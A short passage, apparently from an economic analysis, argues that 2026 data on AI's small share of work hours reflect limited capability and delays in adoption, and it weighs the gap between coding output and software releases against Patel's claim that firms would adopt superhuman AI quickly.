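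On balance, the 2026 data suggest that AI does so little of the work in most occupations mainly because it lacks the capability. In fields where AI is already very good, delay seems to be the main reason its gains shrink. Programmers do 180% more coding with AI, but teams release only 30% more software, and mathematicians have more solved problems than they can absorb. If this interpretation is right, the 2.2% of hours that AI saves today is a poor guide to what superhuman AI would save, and the slow start does not undermine Patel's argument that firms would adopt it quickly. The gap between coding and releases is a bigger problem for his argument, because it appeared after programmers had adopted the AI.
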